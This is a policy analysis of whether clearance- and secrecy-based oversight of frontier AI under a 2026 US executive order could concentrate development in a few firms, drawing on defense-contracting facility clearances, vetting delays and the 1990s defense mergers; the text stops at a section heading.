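# Do security-clearance requirements in AI safety oversight concentrate frontier development in a few firms?

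## What a security gate is and how it could shut firms out

In 2026 the US government began to run part of its oversight of artificial intelligence through the national security agencies. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) the government would like to examine before release. The remaining terms are in a voluntary framework that the White House finished at the start of August and reviewed with a small group of companies, but did not publish. On September 9 more than two dozen advocacy groups from left and right asked for its release. They warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's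 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the framework only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture, and entrench" those companies' models. Whether oversight that depends on clearances and secrecy concentrates frontier development in a few firms is still an open question.

A security gate is any rule that requires clearance, vetting or access to classified information to take part in a market or a review. The most complete American example governs defense contracting, which is also where most of the vocabulary comes from.

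### Clearances, sponsors and secure rooms

The federal definitions in eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* grade classified information by the harm its disclosure would do to national security: damage for confidential material, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. A personnel clearance is a government finding that a named person may see such information up to a given level. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, explain that the applicant must be a US citizen and that a government agency must sponsor the application because the job requires access. Non-citizens can obtain at most a limited authorization, up to secret. Passing the background investigation makes a person eligible, but access also requires a job that calls for it and a need to see the particular material. A clearance may go inactive if its holder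 moves to a job without classified work.

A facility clearance is the equivalent finding about a company. Under the rule in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company must exist under US law, be located on US territory, have a record of lawful dealing and be free of foreign influence that officials judge incompatible with the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all hold clearances. A company cannot apply for itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, so a newcomer depends on a customer or a possible rival to start the process. Even a cleared company needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises.

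The most closely held intelligence also requires a SCIF. NIST's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)* defines this as a room, building or installation accredited to the standards of the Director of National Intelligence for processing, storing or discussing such material.

These requirements apply to classified contracts, which are government contracts whose performance requires access to classified information. The contract document itself may be unclassified. The requirements also apply to bids and negotiations that involve classified information, so a company may need its clearance before it wins a contract. The prime contractor, the company that contracts directly with the government and hires subcontractors, must hold a clearance at least as high as theirs, even if only the subcontractors access classified information.

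### Three strengths of gate in AI oversight

AI overseers can use parts of the security-clearance system without adopting all of it. They can keep their criteria classified, limit who may read them, or require vetted people to do the work in secure facilities.

By themselves, classified criteria put every developer in the same position. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and officials share the resulting assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company with no cleared employees could in principle submit its model and learn the result, but it could not check whether the assessment was correct. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

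The situation changes once some developers may read the rules and others may not. Access can depend on a clearance or simply on an invitation. The order requires classification only for the benchmark, and the administration itself chose who could see the framework. Three labs gave feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described companies without an invitation that day as still in the dark. More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed who has access to the framework as an unresolved question.

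A company must do far more to pass a gate on the work itself, because it has to vet its researchers and secure its premises. Defense contracting works this way. Executive Order 14409 contains no clearance requirement for developers' staff and expressly creates no mandatory license. Some features of the review are closer to such a gate, though. Axios' sources described a 30-day period in which models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use. Companies can also vet staff without clearances. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes that American labs screen staff according to risk, so that they can protect their work and still recruit the best researchers from abroad.

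A regime may have one of these without the others. For example, cleared testers could apply a published standard, or uncleared engineers could submit a model for testing against a secret one, so the remedies differ. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) gives what is probably the best argument for secrecy, which is that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what reviewers do and don't check. It then answers that the government could publish who conducts the review, and on what timetable, while keeping the tests' contents secret. That would remove the invitation list but keep the benchmark classified.

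### Concentration and capture

Concentration means how far a market's sales or spending lie with a few firms. The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which US antitrust agencies use, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* has the example of a market in which four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

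30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many equally small firms scores close to zero. The agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

The index measures market concentration regardless of its cause. If the two 20 percent firms in the example merge, the score rises to 30² + 30² + 40², or 3,400. It rises to the same score if one of them leaves the market because it cannot get a facility clearance and the other picks up all its customers.

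Whether a gate increases concentration also depends on which market is measured. Two companies could end up with every classified AI contract at the Pentagon while ten continue training frontier models for other customers, leaving frontier development no more concentrated than before. The gate would affect the wider market only if classified work gave companies something they could use elsewhere, such as revenue, early knowledge of the rules or a reputation for government approval.

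Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is skewed toward the interests of the firms it regulates. It often occurs alongside concentration, since a handful of firms can more easily agree on what to ask of a regulator, and a compliant regulator can write rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. But either can occur alone. A well-meaning official can accidentally concentrate a market with an expensive rule, and an industry of hundreds of firms can capture its regulator. The comments three labs made on a draft are evidence that they had access, but evidence of capture would be a change they obtained that served them at the public's expense.

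### How a gate could favor incumbents

The most obvious way a security gate could shut firms out is through fixed costs. A secure room costs about the same whatever the size of its owner, so it is a heavier burden for small companies. For illustration, a $5 million room would consume 10 percent of a year's revenue at a company with $50 million in revenue, but 0.05 percent at one with $10 billion. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) describes small and midsized contractors that must invest millions before they know whether they have won the work. It adds that a company cannot win classified work without a SCIF, and cannot justify the SCIF without the work. Unknown rules can also act as a fixed cost. The Next Web points out that a developer who knows a review's parameters in advance can build for them, while others have to guess. This is an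 argument from incentives, and nobody has yet measured the cost of guessing.

Delay is a separate barrier, because money does not always shorten it. A newcomer has to wait for clearances that an incumbent already holds. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which processes facility clearances for the Pentagon, reported in *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) that it was rejecting 53 percent of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of the clearance packages that followed. The average clearance package went through the process two and a half times. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* gives a more recent figure of 67 percent returned as incomplete, which it dates to December 2025. Personnel clearances have been getting faster. USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* reports that the backlog of initial investigations fell by 65 percent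 over 2025, to about 100,000 cases, and that the official targets are 40 days for secret and 75 for top secret. These last two sources are trade blogs, so their figures are indicative at best. Even a wait of a few months matters more in AI than in shipbuilding, because by the time it ends, the developer's model may no longer be the one worth reviewing.

Cleared staff are scarce, and the rules tie them to employers that already have classified work. A company without a facility clearance cannot give a cleared engineer classified work, and an engineer who joins one risks having their clearance become inactive. The citizenship requirement narrows the pool further, which is a particular problem for AI labs because they recruit researchers worldwide. Large labs face this problem too, but they can assign eligible citizens to the classified project and keep everyone else on other work, while a team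 of fifteen may not have enough people to split up this way.

Unequal knowledge of the rules could also shut firms out. The companies at the August meeting learned how the government would proceed, and some had already sent back edits to a draft. What they learned may be of limited use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reports that the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the final text, so they were working from memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as roughly the government telling industry "you know what I mean", and it is hard to build a product around knowledge that vague. The chance to comment on the draft is probably a bigger advantage, since it lets a company shape the rule.

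### How a gate could help challengers

A security gate that applies only to the leading firms puts a burden on them that their competitors avoid. Axios reported that the framework excludes open models, and that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it, so they would not have to wait for the 30-day review. Nolan found people who expected this to help firms that are trying to catch up, because they would meet fewer obstacles. Others expected the reverse, because customers would drift toward closed models that look "government-approved". Exemption would hurt firms if buyers treat the review as a seal of quality, and help them if buyers care mostly about price and speed of release.

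The government can also pay firms' entry costs, or at least lower them. Plante Moran points to underused federal SCIFs and commercial suites that are beginning to take tenants, which would let firms rent space instead of making a large investment. Officials can also sponsor a promising company while it is still competing for a contract, because the facility clearance rule allows sponsorship at that stage if the bidder needs classified access to take part. These measures don't shorten the investigation, but they make fixed costs considerably less of a barrier.

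Finally, the buyer may be strong enough to demand rivals. A government that buys most of a product can keep a second supplier in business, which no single customer can do in an ordinary market. It can split its orders or sponsor a newcomer when the incumbent becomes expensive. The government also runs the security gate, so it can let competitors in if it wants them. If few firms get through for years, that may reflect what the government wanted or was willing to pay for.

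### Whether the gate is the cause

Security gates usually surround technologies that are expensive and dangerous and have few customers. Few firms survive under those conditions even without a gate, so the presence of clearances in a concentrated market is weak evidence that they caused the concentration. In every case, the question is whether the gate caused it or whether something else that came with the gate did, such as a falling budget, a run of mergers or the cost of computing power.

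A security gate can keep new firms out without driving existing ones out, and timing can help distinguish the two effects. If clearance rules hardly changed for decades and the number of firms then collapsed within a few years, the rules alone cannot explain the collapse. They might still explain why no new firms entered afterward.

The gate's effect is easier to judge when there is a similar market without clearance requirements to compare against. If commercial customers also buy from only three or four suppliers, the gate adds little to concentration. If the commercial market has twenty suppliers and the classified one has three, the gate may well be the cause, though the classified product may also be harder to make.

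Histories of companies that tried to enter and failed are more direct evidence, but they are harder to find. If a capable firm with money and a willing customer gave up because it couldn't find a sponsor, that is strong evidence that the gate shuts firms out. Such records undercount the problem because they omit companies that looked at the requirements and never applied.

The cost of the gate also has to be compared with the other costs of entry. If few companies could afford to enter anyway, a requirement that adds one percent to the total is unlikely to be what keeps firms out, unless it also brings a delay or a refusal that money cannot fix.

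Changes to the security gate are the closest thing to an experiment on whether it shuts firms out. If it does, new firms should appear when officials open shared secure rooms or speed up clearance investigations. Writing about the White House framework, The Next Web similarly suggests that the coalition's complaint is testable and that briefing open-source developers would settle most of it. If the administration briefed them and they still fell just as far behind, the cause would have to lie elsewhere.

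## Facility clearances, cleared workers and secure rooms in US defense contracting

American defense contractors have needed security clearances for classified work for decades, and thousands of them have obtained one. *Industrial Security* (2026), an April 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports more than 12,500 cleared facilities. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees them and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. Some of these facilities, which officials call "non-possessing", never hold classified material. One company can own many facilities, so the number of cleared companies is smaller, but clearance rules clearly do not limit classified work to five or ten firms. If the rules favor large companies, they must do so through the cost of entry for new companies and the terms on which those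 companies are admitted.

### How a small firm gets a facility clearance

*Industrial Security as A Barrier to Non-Traditional Vendor Participation* (Astafan, Browning and colleagues, 2023), by four military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives a step-by-step guide to the process from the applicant's side. An imaginary company of twelve engineers can serve as an example. It has written software that picks out submarines in sonar recordings, and the Navy would like to try the software on classified data.

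The company first registers as a federal vendor by answering about 130 questions in eight sections. If the answers are verified, it usually receives its identification codes within seven business days and can then search for open contracts.

Next, the company needs a sponsor, either a Navy contracting office or a cleared prime contractor. The sponsor files the request in DCSA's online system, with the contract number, the level of clearance and an unclassified description of what the company will see. It must also attach a DD 254, the form that specifies a contract's security requirements. The search for a sponsor has no deadline, so it can continue until the company runs out of money.

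Once DCSA accepts the request, it emails the company and the deadlines begin. The company has 20 days to submit a complete package, and its key managers have 45 days to complete background questionnaires and give fingerprints. To use the online system, the company needs a digital certificate, which means mailing copies of two identity documents to a private vendor and waiting about ten business days. This takes up about two of the first three weeks, and some companies immediately ask for an extension of 14 to 21 business days.

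The package includes a form on foreign ownership, control or influence. In the version that Astafan and colleagues reproduce, the company must disclose any foreign holder of 5 percent or more of its shares, along with foreign directors, foreign debts and agreements with foreign persons. It must also disclose whether 5 percent of its revenue comes from a single foreign source, or 30 percent from foreign sources in total. A "yes" answer leads to more paperwork and sometimes to measures that limit the foreign party's influence. A start-up that has raised money abroad is therefore in a worse position than one with only American investors.

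Large companies also have trouble with this form. In March, industry members of NISPPAC, a committee in which officials and cleared contractors discuss the rules, complained about having to list every agreement with a foreign person on the revised version. They said this took months of internal coordination, much of it over irrelevant commercial arrangements (NISPPAC, 2026). A twelve-person company could probably answer the same question in an afternoon.

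The sonar company must also appoint a security officer and an insider-threat official. It lists both as key managers, along with its senior manager and, if it is a private corporation, its board chair. DCSA then starts background investigations on those who need a clearance. The company also supplies business records such as its bylaws, stock ledger and board minutes. Missing or incomplete records are the most common reason for rejection.

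The last step is an inspection. DCSA's checklist has 234 items, of which at least 82 apply to every facility. The other 152 apply only to companies that will keep classified material on site.

A company that also needs its own SCIF faces a longer wait. At the March meeting, the industry member speaking for the physical security working group said facility accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. The sonar company could avoid that wait by remaining non-possessing and doing its classified work in someone else's secure space, traditionally the government's or a prime contractor's.

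### Why small firms end up under prime contractors

A company needs a clearance to read a classified solicitation, and it needs a sponsor to get the clearance. The sponsor usually needs a contract to justify the request. Astafan and colleagues call this the contract-sponsorship paradox.

The rule that lets officials sponsor a bidder offers a way out of the circle, and the sponsor can attach a government letter approving access before the award. But an official has to decide that a company with no record of classified work is worth the effort. The study doesn't report how often officials sponsor such companies, which would help considerably in judging how serious the problem is.

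Many small firms therefore start as subcontractors, because a cleared prime contractor can sponsor them. The prime contractor also knows the paperwork, has secure rooms, and gives the newcomer some credibility. Astafan and colleagues object that this arrangement puts what they consider a governmental responsibility in the hands of a profit-making company. They also think that depending on a prime contractor's clearances and buildings stifles independent innovation.

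The prime contractor's incentives depend on what the newcomer sells. If the prime is building a sonar system and lacks good detection software, it gains by sponsoring the twelve engineers. If it already sells such software, it would be sponsoring a rival. Kamp (2025), in *Process Innovation Pilots*, cites research indicating that established firms have more reason to defend against products that could replace their own than against products that complement them. Kamp, a special assistant to the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, concludes that entry is probably simpler for a company whose product benefits the incumbent.

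A clearance rule that pushes small firms into subcontracting does not necessarily reduce the number of firms doing classified work. It can leave thousands of them in business while a few keep the prime contracts and the direct relationship with the customer. A count of cleared facilities would miss this concentration, while a measure based on prime contracts would capture it but also count the subcontractors' share of the money as the prime contractor's.

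### The Naval Postgraduate School study

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, proposed the study after small-business leaders complained about the clearance process. The authors consulted seven government bodies, including DCSA itself, and eight companies with between five and 80,000 employees. They arrived at seven obstacles:

1. The process is complex, with 11 significant procedures.
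2. The instructions are scattered over 18 guides on four websites, and some are available only as attachments inside other documents.
3. The official language assumes a background in government or security. One heading in the handbook includes the words "Noting Excluded Entity's Exclusion".
4. Small firms often have to become subcontractors to find a sponsor.
5. A firm needs a sponsor to get a contract, and often a contract to get a sponsor.
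6. Applying is free, but the staff, space and certificates that a clearance requires are not.
7. The DD 254 is hard to complete and keep up to date, especially when a firm has several classified contracts and the officials responsible for them change jobs.

The first three obstacles are mostly the difficulty of learning the system. This is harder for a newcomer than for a company with a security department, but a consultant or a better website could help. Obstacles four and five are more serious for competition because they make entry depend on somebody else's decision, so a firm can be shut out even if it is competent, solvent and willing to do all the paperwork.

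The study's cost estimate is too high because it miscalculates office rent. It lists an average salary of about $86,000 a year for a facility security officer, $185 for a digital certificate, and $456,000 a year for 1,000 square feet of office space at $38 per square foot. American office rents are normally quoted per year, so the space would cost $38,000, one-twelfth of the study's figure. This correction lowers the total for the three items from $542,000 to about $124,000 a year. For a company with $2 million in revenue, that is about 6 percent of revenue, a serious expense but hardly a prohibitive one. The total does not include building a SCIF, which costs far more. A non-possessing company may need no additional space.

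The paper proposes letting companies obtain their digital certificates and submit fingerprints earlier, and replacing the sponsorship request with the DD 254 alone. It estimates that these changes would save 40 to 65 business days. It also recommends 50 new case managers at DCSA, model application packages, more interim clearances, grants or loans, and an appeals process for companies, which at the time had no formal way to contest a refusal. A proposed application called "TurboFCL", after the tax software TurboTax, would put the instructions and forms in one place.

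Replacing the sponsorship request with a DD 254 would remove a stage of paperwork but would not resolve the paradox. The form describes the security requirements of a particular contract, so the company would still need a customer willing to issue the form.

The study is informative about how the process works but much less so about how many firms it keeps out. The authors chose their companies through what they call a trusted network. Two of the eight, MetaSCIF and Nooks, sell access to classified facilities and so have a commercial interest in the problem. Another, Collins Aerospace, belongs to one of the largest defense groups. The network did include some companies that had given up on a clearance, which counts in the study's favor.

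The interviewers asked how long the process had lasted, how many staff hours it had taken and what it had cost, but the study does not report any company's answers. It also has no comparison group, such as similar firms that bid only on unclassified work, and no measure of market shares.

Some of the same complaints were still appearing more than two years later. One contractor wrote to the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting about replacing a security container, a safe for classified documents, of a type the government is phasing out. The company had a DD 254 showing that it needed one and a letter from its contracting officer, but it had spent over a year trying to get the account code required to place the order. It suspected that big companies could order with just a letter because they already had the code. That is one firm's guess, but it shows how a minor administrative requirement can delay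 a smaller contractor without affecting an established one.

### The wait for cleared workers

A company with a facility clearance also needs cleared workers. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, gave official processing times for contractors in the last quarter of 2025. Excluding the slowest tenth of cases, a Top Secret clearance took an average of 227 days and a Secret clearance 156. In September 2026, DCSA presented averages over all cases, which ClearanceJobs reported as 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret.

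The official government-wide figures look much better, because the ones that agencies publicize most cover only the investigation, the background check done before an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming personnel vetting, gives the investigation times for April to June 2026 in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

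| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, fastest 90%, late 2025 | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractors, whole process, all cases, presented September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Government-wide, investigation only, fastest 90%, April–June 2026 | 67 days | 49 days | Performance Accountability Council |
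| Government-wide, investigation only, all cases, April–June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days | Performance Accountability Council |

(The council's own categories are "high risk", which includes Top Secret, and "moderate risk", which includes Secret.)

For a company waiting to put an engineer on a contract, only the total time to get a clearance matters. Contractors' Top Secret cases take more than three times the 75-day target, and their Secret cases take nearly five times the 40-day target.

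The two sets of figures diverge because faster investigations moved the queue to adjudication. In early 2026 DCSA was completing investigations faster than it had in over a decade, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for that quarter. Donna McLeod of DCSA told the March meeting that the resulting influx of cases had created an adjudication backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases. In the September figures, adjudication takes 126 of the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, and the investigation takes 97. For a Secret clearance, adjudication takes 117 days and the investigation takes 59.

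The investigation backlog has also started to grow again. The council's next report put it at 121,000 cases, up from about 100,000. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter and attributes the rise partly to follow-up on people who already hold clearances. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about all these numbers, as is GAO's finding that the government's data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight. In a separate review, GAO concluded that average times for initial Top Secret clearances had lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

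The director of the Pentagon's hearings office told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. This suggests that clearance rules affect competition mostly through delay rather than refusal, at least among people who apply. The figure is weak evidence of how strict the standards are, because employers presumably avoid putting forward people who are likely to fail.

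### What cleared staff are worth to a company

Clearance delays favor companies that already have cleared employees. Moving a vetted worker to another organization within the Pentagon's system takes up to two days, according to the council's supplement, compared with eight months for a new Top Secret clearance. A contractor with cleared engineers can name them in its bid and start work soon after winning, while the sonar company would have to offer engineers who might not be able to start for most of a year. A customer in a hurry could reasonably choose the contractor even if its software is worse.

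Close to a million contractor employees are in the government's continuous vetting program, which replaces periodic reinvestigations with automatic record checks. ClearanceJobs reports 984,000, while *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports 948,000 from the same presentation, so one of the two probably transposed the digits. Either figure is more than 75 people per cleared facility. Nearly all of these people already have jobs, so a new firm has to hire them away from other employers or wait for new clearances.

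Such scarcity should raise pay, and ClearanceJobs describes the industry as "competing aggressively for cleared talent". The official vetting reports give no estimate of a pay premium because they track processing times and case numbers, not wages. A simple comparison of salaries would not isolate the premium either. Many cleared jobs are in expensive places and well-paid technical fields, so their holders might earn more than average even if clearances were easy to get. A useful estimate would have to compare people with and without clearances who have the same skills and work in the same city.

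The cost of waiting for a clearance roughly indicates its value to an employer. An engineer on $150,000 a year earns about $100,000 during a 243-day wait. If the company has no other work for that engineer, it would save money by paying a cleared candidate up to $100,000 extra in the first year. The wait costs a large contractor less because it can usually give a new employee unclassified work in the meantime. The companies that most need to hire people who are already cleared are therefore often the least able to outbid others for them.

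An Air Force pilot program cut the time needed to give cleared contractors access to the most sensitive intelligence by 60 to 80 percent. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that this recovered about $100 million a year in work that companies could not otherwise have billed. That figure covers only the Air Force and one kind of access.

The incumbents' advantage has two limits. First, many people can start work before their vetting is complete. The council's supplement estimates that about 80 percent of workers undergoing vetting can begin on a preliminary determination, which relies on quick checks while the full investigation continues. But that figure includes jobs without access to classified information, and only about half of the agencies supplied data, so it probably overstates how much this helps classified contractors.

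Cleared workers also do not always move freely. LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH told the committee's September meeting that unresolved continuous vetting alerts had kept some employees from taking new positions, as Jamison reports. Contractors asked DCSA for expected processing times, which they do not currently have. An incumbent with a thousand cleared employees can send someone else, while a small company may be waiting for its only specialist.

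### Interim clearances, rented rooms and government sponsors

Interim facility clearances are the simplest of the government's several ways to make entry easier, because the rules already allow them. DCSA can grant a company temporary access while it finishes the full review. Astafan and colleagues recommend using interim clearances more during bidding, so that small firms can see a classified solicitation and compete for it. They do not report how many companies receive them. An interim clearance shortens the wait, but a company still needs a sponsor to be considered for one.

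MetaSCIF and Nooks offer shared classified workspace, so clients don't have to pay to build their own. Congress went further in the defense authorization act for 2025 with a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems. Officials call this arrangement Classified Infrastructure as a Service. At the March 2026 meeting, industry's spokesman called the legislation a major success for small businesses. The minutes describe what the service allows but not how many companies have used it.

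A Pentagon official at the same meeting said that classified services would resolve up to 70 percent of the issues raised in a study by the research organization MITRE, which made more than 170 recommendations on security in defense acquisition. If that is even roughly right, the secure room will become much less of a barrier, though firms that rent one would still need a sponsor and cleared employees.

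DARPA's BRIDGES program gives small companies a way to be sponsored for a facility clearance without first winning an ordinary classified contract or finding a prime contractor to sponsor them. A company submits a short proposal on one of the government's topics. If officials select it, the company joins a consortium, and the government sponsors its clearance and gives it access to classified workspaces and networks. Members also meet government staff every quarter to discuss classified problems.

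BRIDGES is a pilot, and Astafan and colleagues doubt that DARPA could manage a much larger version. They considered having the Defense Innovation Unit run the program instead, but judged that it was poorly suited to classified work and sponsored too few contracts. They don't say how many companies have obtained clearances through the program.

DCSA is also trying to speed up its own work. Its June 2026 plan (DCSA 2026) set a target of completing facility clearances and foreign-ownership reviews within 14 days in 90 percent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. By the end of fiscal year 2027, DCSA plans to replace its old computer system with one that would do some of what the officers wanted from TurboFCL. GAO warned in April that DCSA had not involved the system's users throughout its development and so risked repeating old problems. DCSA is also preparing a new handbook meant to reduce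 the number of rejected sponsorship requests.

The 14-day target is ambitious, but it covers only the time after DCSA receives the package. It excludes finding a sponsor, preparing the package and any construction, which are the stages where newcomers are at the greatest disadvantage. Another reform saves time only for companies that are already cleared. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas for classified material if they follow DCSA's procedures.

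Resources may explain part of the slow progress. According to GAO, DCSA spent about $103 million on industrial security in fiscal year 2023, compared with $1.2 to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people. Industrial security spending had risen to $163 million by 2025, partly because of the new computer system, and the staff grew by 19 percent that year to 479. More than half of the additional employees went to headquarters, partly because Congress had given the agency more companies to vet, so some of the new capacity will go to new duties.

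The count of cleared facilities shows no sign that these measures have already let in large numbers of new companies. Astafan and colleagues gave it as 12,500 in 2023, and GAO's figure for 2026 is "more than 12,500". However, both are rounded numbers from the agency's own descriptions, and new companies could have replaced ones that left.

### Whether clearance rules reduce the number of bidders

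In *Security Clearances*, a January 2021 talk, Paul Bracken of the Yale School of Management used standard business-school frameworks to make the economic argument that clearances can make it harder for small, innovative firms to bid successfully on defense contracts. He argued that the problem was getting much worse as small and medium-sized companies, venture capital and network technologies grew more important.

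The steps of the clearance process make this plausible. A young company may wait a year for permission to compete while its investors expect it to grow quickly. If some of its venture funding is foreign, it faces another review. A start-up can also decide that defense work is not worth the trouble because, unlike a specialized shipyard, it usually has other customers. If innovation comes increasingly from companies with that choice, the same clearance rules will do more damage than they did when most military technology came from dedicated contractors.

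Bracken's argument is about incentives, however, and other obstacles could produce the same result. Kamp compares three lists of barriers to entering a market: a general one from the business scholar Michael Porter, one from the Pentagon and one from a survey of industry views. Between them, the lists include slow procurement, unpredictable demand, cybersecurity costs and mergers. Clearances do not appear by name on any list, although broad items such as "non-commercial business processes and regulations" could include them. They do feature prominently in a separate list of barriers to innovation from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which mentions limited access to SCIFs, outdated standards for building them and insufficient support for clearance investigations.

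Kamp's spending data suggest another limit on what clearance reform could achieve, because the right to bid does not help a newly cleared company when a contract is not open to bids. Almost 45 percent of defense award dollars in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 went to contracts awarded without competition. Nearly all individual contract actions were competitive, so the noncompetitive ones must have been large.

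Intermittent income can also make a clearance hard to keep. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2025, 4,632 small businesses received at least one award from the Pentagon's main research program for small firms, but in a typical year only about one in five of them received one. A cleared company must pay a security officer every year, so one that wins awards only in some years may be unable to maintain a clearance even if it can obtain one. Such a firm's exit should be attributed to both the clearance requirement and the government's buying patterns.

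At a DARPA event in December 2024, officials removed most of these obstacles at once. The agency invited 77 applicants to present ideas that combined AI and biotechnology. All of the proposed work was unclassified, the awards were under $300,000, and officials used standard terms and decided quickly. They made 42 awards, and nearly 70 percent of the recipients had never worked for DARPA before. New firms are evidently willing to work for the Pentagon under these conditions. But the event differed from a classified competition in size and speed as well as secrecy, so the result does not isolate the effect of clearances.

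None of these three works measures how clearance rules affect the number of bidders or market shares. The case that clearances deter small firms rests on the design of the process, interviews and economic reasoning. That is enough to show that the barrier exists, but not how many more serious competitors would enter if it were removed.

BRIDGES could provide better evidence. Officials score proposals and select only some applicants, so they could compare companies that were narrowly selected with companies that were narrowly rejected. If the sponsored companies went on to win their own classified contracts, while the others stayed out or worked only as subcontractors, sponsorship would be the likely reason. If both groups fared about the same, the main barrier would be something else, perhaps budgets or the government's preference for suppliers it already knows.

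## The defense mergers of the 1990s and what caused them

During the 1990s the number of US aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) takes these counts from a 2002 commission on the aerospace industry. Much of what these companies sell requires cleared staff and premises, so clearance requirements may at first appear to have caused the consolidation.

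The figures cover only the largest contractors. *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) reports that the top five received 31.3 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars in 2000, so more than two-thirds still went to other firms. The count also depends on which firms qualify as major prime contractors. Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2018), in *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies Within Industrial Sectors*, report that the number fell from 50 to six between 1993 and 2000.

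The Department of Defense's counts by type of weapon are more informative. Six of its ten categories are below.

| US contractors making | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ten categories together had 62 suppliers in 1990, 31 in 1998 and 25 in 2020, counting a company once for each category it belongs to. More than four-fifths of the decline had happened by 1998.

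These counts record exits more reliably than arrivals. The 2020 entry for launch vehicles lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin, although SpaceX was already launching military satellites by then. In *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry*, Greenfield and Brady (2008) similarly criticize a chart of the mergers popular at defense conferences for disregarding new entrants.

### The 1993 dinner and the four largest mergers

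The defense budget peaked in 1985 and fell by 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush, as the Cold War ended. President Clinton then cut it by almost 8 percent in real terms for fiscal year 1994. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) describes how the Pentagon's head of acquisition told a group of executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable.

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 chief executives to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who then ran Martin Marietta, recalls the evening in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023). Perry showed a chart of how many companies the Pentagon could afford to keep in business in each of 16 categories of equipment. It could afford two companies in six of the categories and one company in another seven. The officials said the companies would have to decide for themselves who merged with whom.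 Augustine told a reporter the next day that it had been "a last supper", and the dinner became known by that name.

The Pentagon also helped pay for the mergers. In July 1993 John Deutch, then the undersecretary for acquisition, allowed companies to bill the government for merger costs. Brookings' *Merger Mania* reports that he did so after the heads of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes pressured Perry. Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion in reimbursements. Brookings considers this a fleecing of taxpayers, while Augustine maintains that the mergers saved the government a great deal of money. The reimbursements ended in 1998.

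Carril and Duggan identify the four largest mergers between major contractors:

- Northrop bought Grumman in May 1994.
- Lockheed and Martin Marietta combined in March 1995.
- Boeing and McDonnell Douglas combined in August 1997.
- Raytheon acquired Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments in 1997.

A fifth merger, between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, was announced in July 1997. The Justice Department opposed it with the Pentagon's support, and the companies abandoned it a year later.

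### Budgets, permission and a national merger boom

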